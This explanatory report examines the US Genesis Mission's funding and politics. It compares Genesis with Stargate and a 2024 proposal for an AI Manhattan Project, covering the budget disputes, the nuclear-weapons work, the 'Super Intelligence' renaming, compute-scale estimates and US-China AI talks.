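On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. Smith (2026) itemises some of it in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. The largest item is from the Pentagon, which expected to contribute more than $200 million for the 2026 fiscal year and at least $1.3 billion for the next. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research at universities, put $380 million into 20 automated laboratories, more than $80 million into data infrastructure and up to $100 million into datasets for AI. With the Energy Department's $293 million call, these items come to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the total. More than a dozen other agencies, including NASA and the health department, are also contributing. Some contributions are data and facilities, which are hard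 to price.

Little of this looks like new money. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that Kratsios told a House committee the funds would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion was for a fiscal year that had not yet started. The announcement mostly shows how agencies intend to use their budgets.

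Congress would have to approve any new money. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed capping Genesis spending across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

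Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that he also wants lawmakers to write Genesis into law. That would protect it from a later president, who could revoke the current order with a signature. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", and the ten-year deadline for its headline goal, doubling American scientific productivity, falls after the current administration ends.

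### The dispute over research funds

If Congress does not add money, Genesis has to rely on existing research budgets. By November 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the mission, which Gil disputed in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He is asking Congress for additional investment and presents the programme as short of money. That is consistent with his denial, but Genesis could be short of money and still be taking funds from other programmes.

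The disagreement may be partly about what counts as diverting money. The department announced its first $320 million less than three weeks after the order, too soon for Congress to have voted on a Genesis budget, so it must have used funds it already had. If officials had planned to spend those funds on AI anyway, no other field lost anything. A fair test would compare what the department's other research programmes received with what Congress had intended for them. The Senate's proposed ceiling would limit how much the department could move into Genesis, whether or not it has diverted money so far.

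Axios reported a wider objection from critics, who found it hard to reconcile a programme to double scientific productivity with the administration's simultaneous cuts to science. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up. He said he did not know the details, and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. He also defended a proposed rule, opposed by thousands of scientists, that would let political appointees instead of peer reviewers choose which proposals receive federal grants.

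Genesis depends on the people whose grants are at risk. University researchers lead 60% of the projects chosen in July and train the students who would use the Platform, and the AI models need new experimental data as well as old. These cuts do not show that Genesis is a bad programme, and a supporter could argue that AI matters most when money is tight. In *The Genesis Mission*, the think tank CSIS called the programme a "high-conviction bet" that AI can speed up research, but noted that other policies had sent mixed signals about the administration's commitment to scientists.

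### The nuclear-weapons side

The order lists "production plants" and "national security sites" among the mission's resources and requires the Platform to follow classification rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) mentioned the US nuclear stockpile and "defense-ready" materials in its account of the launch. By July 2026 the mission's challenges included designing weapons faster. The Pentagon shares that challenge with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads and oversees Los Alamos.

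The nuclear weapons work in Genesis has the most direct link to the Manhattan Project, and the public knows least about it. In the commitments that Smith lists, the White House did not put a price on the weapons-design challenge. AI could help with warheads in much the same way as with SPARC, by approximating slow simulations. These simulations matter more because the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. But classification rules would prevent outsiders from judging whether the designs were any better.

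### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The Department of Energy's July announcement referred to "AI-driven" discovery. On October 8 the department wrote that the new awards would "unleash scientific discoveries with Super Intelligence (SI)". It launched a fellowship the same day to train an "SI-ready" workforce (*Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026).

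Trump had ordered the change in late September, when he signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal communications and documents, according to Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. He called the new term "much more accurate". AI researchers normally use superintelligence to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, and some experts found the government's usage more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

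The funded work does not seem to have changed with the label. The October projects belong to the portfolio that the department began announcing in July, and several still have "AI" in their titles. The SPARC project will build an "AI-enabled digital twin". The RNA project has "Secure AI Advantage" in its title, but the department's description refers to "training SI models". None of the descriptions lists surpassing human minds in general as a goal.

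The government also hasn't fully adopted the new wording. The State Department applied it to emails, speeches and job titles but not to legal language or historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. In early December, Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

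## Did Stargate or the Genesis Mission carry out the 2024 proposal?

Neither Stargate nor the Genesis Mission carried out the proposal. The Commission wanted Congress to pay companies to develop AGI for the United States and to give their orders priority over almost all others. Stargate's founders planned to spend on the scale of that proposal, but for OpenAI's benefit. Genesis is a government programme, but it is small and aims to improve science.

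| | 2024 proposal | Stargate | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The Commission, as advice to Congress | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX | President Trump, by executive order |
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China | Data centres for OpenAI | Faster scientific research with AI |
| Who pays | Congress | Investors, lenders and partner companies | Federal agencies, mostly from existing budgets, with computing and tools from companies |
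| Contracting authority | "Broad multiyear" authority | Private contracts | No new authority |
| Priority rating | DX | None known | None in the order |
| Who owns the results | Unspecified | The companies | Varies with the agreement |

### Did any AI item get a DX rating?

There is no public sign that either did. The Commission wanted a priority rating for AI equipment in general. The Navy's procurement rules, *5211.603 Procedures*, show what usually qualifies for that rating: Trident missile submarines, missile defence, the president's helicopters and the aircraft that relay orders to nuclear forces. Two entries are listed only as "Program 390" and "Program 341", so an outsider cannot rule out a secret AI project. But such a broad rating would be hard to hide, because suppliers would have to know about it to obey it, and electric utilities would notice when their transformers came late.

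In April 2026 Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act to help with power supply, covering grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure, according to *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026). The grid determination relies on section 303, which lets the government buy equipment or pay manufacturers to expand. That could eventually shorten everyone's wait for transformers, whereas a DX rating would move AI companies to the front of the existing queue.

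Wright has a similar tool. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), an internal order from August, describes the department's power to place rated orders or authorise others to do so. The Genesis order includes no instruction for him to use this power.

The act also came up in the Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had ethical objections to unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). The Commission had wanted the act to help AI companies get equipment, but the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic for not accepting its terms, and later labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

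### Do the Pentagon's contracts count?

Kuiken had said the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and the Pentagon has signed many. In the summer of 2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to put their products on classified networks, according to the Dallas Express' *Pentagon Strikes Major Deals With OpenAI, NVIDIA And 5 More AI Leaders* (2026). The Pentagon has also added a government version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models.

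The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies mostly buy models that already exist. The companies developed them with private money for a general market, and the Pentagon pays to use and adapt them. The Commission wanted the government to fund a capability that nobody had, and the contracts are far too small to do that. The four from 2025 could total $800 million, which would pay for about a fifth of one building at Abilene's prices.

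The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not appear to call for a single national project either. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* lists "promoting competition over centralized planning" among the strategy's elements. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, General Leslie Groves was in charge of all the parallel efforts to make bomb fuel. The Pentagon wants to be able to swap one company's product for another's. According to Soldier Systems Daily (2026), its AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, is responsible for "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters". The public contracts show the Pentagon buying AI as a large customer, but the January strategy has a classified annex, so the Pentagon may also be paying for something more ambitious.

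### How big would an AI Manhattan Project be?

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion after adjusting for inflation. This understates the effort, because the American economy is now about nine times as large in real terms. GDP in 1944 was about $224 billion, so the project cost 0.9% of one year's output. The same share of America's 2025 GDP, roughly $30.5 trillion, would be about $270 billion.

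In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) instead used spending in the peak year, which they put at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo. The table compares these figures with those for Stargate and Genesis, which are based on 2025 GDP.

| | Dollars | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost | Over $30 billion after inflation; about $270 billion as a share of today's economy | 0.9% |
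| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $122 billion as a share of today's economy | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak Apollo year | About $244 billion as a share of today's economy | 0.8% |
| Stargate, whole plan | $500 billion | 1.6% |
| Stargate, plan per year | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Stargate, Abilene campus | $31.2 billion | 0.1% |
| Genesis, announced federal commitments | $5 billion | 0.02% |

If carried out as planned, Stargate would match the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending four years in a row. The only campus in regular use so far has cost about as much as the whole Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation, but only a ninth as much relative to the size of the economy. That excludes spending on the unfinished campuses. Genesis is much smaller on either measure.

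Berg and Ho also estimated how much computation a national project could buy. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and chip performance per dollar rising 30% a year. Running those chips for 100 days at 40% of capacity would allow about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. A second method, which pooled the Nvidia chips American companies were likely to own, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

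The estimate assumes ample political support and leaves out a possible war over Taiwan and the time needed for smaller test runs, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's hardware, so the government's main contribution would be to pool chips that competing companies would otherwise keep for themselves. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would make the largest project four to five times as big and bring progress in computing scale forward by about a year.

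They therefore define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the government starts, that pools private AI resources, and that spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did. Stargate meets only the spending criterion, and most of that spending is still planned, while Genesis meets only the criterion that the government start the project.

### Did private money do the job anyway?

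One could also argue from these numbers that the proposal came true in substance. Private companies are spending on a scale that once required a government, and the federal government helps them with land, permits, power equipment and export controls on their Chinese rivals. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, described something similar in remarks quoted by CAFE, a media company that covers law and politics. She said it had probably been a century since a government "leaned in so much into a particular industry". She was talking about the administration's AI policy in general and did not say that it fulfilled the Commission's proposal.

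The argument is about half right. If the goal was for America to reach AGI before China, a commissioner might not mind who paid for it. But the Commission also wrote of "acquiring" the capability, and under the present arrangement the government would acquire only what a company agreed to sell it. The dispute with Anthropic shows how much that can matter. The private effort is also divided among firms that compete for the same chips and engineers, which a national project would have changed.

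### Owner or customer?

In a South China Morning Post opinion piece, *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang Zhipeng made this difference his main objection. He wrote that during the war the government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, but that it is now "standing in line like any other customer". He noted that the Genesis order tells the energy secretary to get access to proprietary datasets and to write policies on who owns and sells the results. Amazon's pledge to invest up to $50 billion in computing for "US government customers" fits his description.

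Defenders of the comparison can point out that the wartime project also ran on industrial contracts and spent most of its money on construction. Zhang Zhipeng had already conceded that firms such as Chrysler and DuPont took part. But the government still had the Hanford reactors after DuPont left, whereas the chips at Abilene belong to Oracle.

His argument is aimed at Genesis but applies better to Stargate. The government owns the national laboratories, their supercomputers and much of the data that Genesis will use. Universities have had the right to keep inventions from federally funded research since 1980, so any retreat by the state there began long before Trump.

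### Can anyone finish AI, or monopolise it?

In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) objected to the comparison. Li directs the science and cyber security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. Li argued that the Manhattan Project could concentrate its resources because it needed one breakthrough, while AI advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power and is valuable because so many people can use it. Li added that no country could monopolise such a technology, and cited China's progress in algorithms despite American chip controls.

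The lack of a single breakthrough is a serious problem for the 2024 proposal, which tried to set an end point for an open-ended technology. It is less of a problem for Genesis, which is funding almost 300 separate projects and never promised one product. The point about monopoly does not distinguish AI from the bomb, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, only four years after the American test in New Mexico. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a temporary lead, and a supporter of the 2024 proposal could be content with the same in AI.

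A reader's comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a LessWrong forum post, defends the nuclear analogy more directly. Enriching uranium was the hard part of making a bomb and the part outsiders could monitor, and the commenter thinks the huge computing clusters used to train AI are a comparable choke point. The Commission's 2026 finding that export controls have left China well behind in computing power gives this some support. But Chinese developers have produced models that American businesses want to use, whereas a country without enough enriched uranium or plutonium could not make a cheaper bomb that was nearly as good.

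### Congress and the choice of model

Days after Trump signed the Genesis order, CAFE published a commentary on whether a president could launch a project of that scale alone. Roosevelt could hide the bomb's budget because the country was fighting a declared war. According to the commentary, large peacetime science programmes such as Apollo and the Human Genome Project went through Congress, while Genesis was to proceed "subject to available appropriations".

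Trump's approach has somewhat more historical precedent than this suggests. Roosevelt started the bomb project with discretionary funds, and President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, another of the commentary's examples, more than three years before Congress gave it dedicated long-term funding. A president can start such a programme, but only Congress can provide the money to keep it going on a large scale. Congress has so far refused to provide what the White House asked for, so the warning has held up well.

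The commentary also called a bomb programme the wrong model for science. The White House cited Apollo on the same day, so the commentary was wrong to see significance in Trump not choosing it. It was also wrong to treat Genesis as part of a race to AGI, which the order never mentions. Supporters can fairly add that the order claims only to match the Manhattan Project's "urgency and ambition", but that makes the comparison weak, because Apollo was urgent and ambitious too. Secrecy, government ownership and a weapon set the Manhattan Project apart, and Genesis shares little of that outside its nuclear-weapons work.

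### Does the comparison feed a race?

Eric Ross objected to the comparison for a different reason in Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, written after the Energy Department's May 2025 social media post. He sees the wartime project as a warning because fear of Germany kept it going and secrecy stifled the scientists who had doubts. He thinks the same fear is driving AI companies to continue despite their own experts' warnings, and asks, "win what, exactly?" Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also feared that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

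It is easier to show that a race would be dangerous than to show that the Manhattan Project comparison makes it worse. AI companies were competing hard before Wright went to Los Alamos, and they would have continued if he had never mentioned Oppenheimer. Still, there are signs of how the language might do harm. Li read the Genesis order as aimed at China, although it names no country. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) noticed that the Pentagon's January strategy mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a sentence about system architecture. She objects that officials who treat the race as a settled fact never have to defend it. Kuiken's case for the 2024 proposal rested on a similar assumption.

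### Did the talks with China change the framing?

Ross wanted a global effort to demilitarise AI, which would need China's cooperation. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the talks as the two governments' first AI dialogue, though officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. During Xi Jinping's state visit the week of the 2026 talks, the leaders agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

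China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the AI agreement, which it calls the "AI Dialogue", seventh in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

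The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) called this "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. But the agreement goes further than Biden and Xi's understanding of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and was reached three days before the Commission published its proposal.

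Neither meeting ended the talk of a race. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump saying in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." It also reports that when Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic that month, he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that week, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

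China's conduct may do more to change the framing, because much of the argument for racing rests on the assumption that China would never slow down or take precautions. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document with its latest model, including outside evaluations, and that DeepSeek hired a third party to test whether its model could escape human control. A Chinese government framework released in September added loss of control to its list of risks. These are early steps. According to one analysis she cites, developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases since 2021. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
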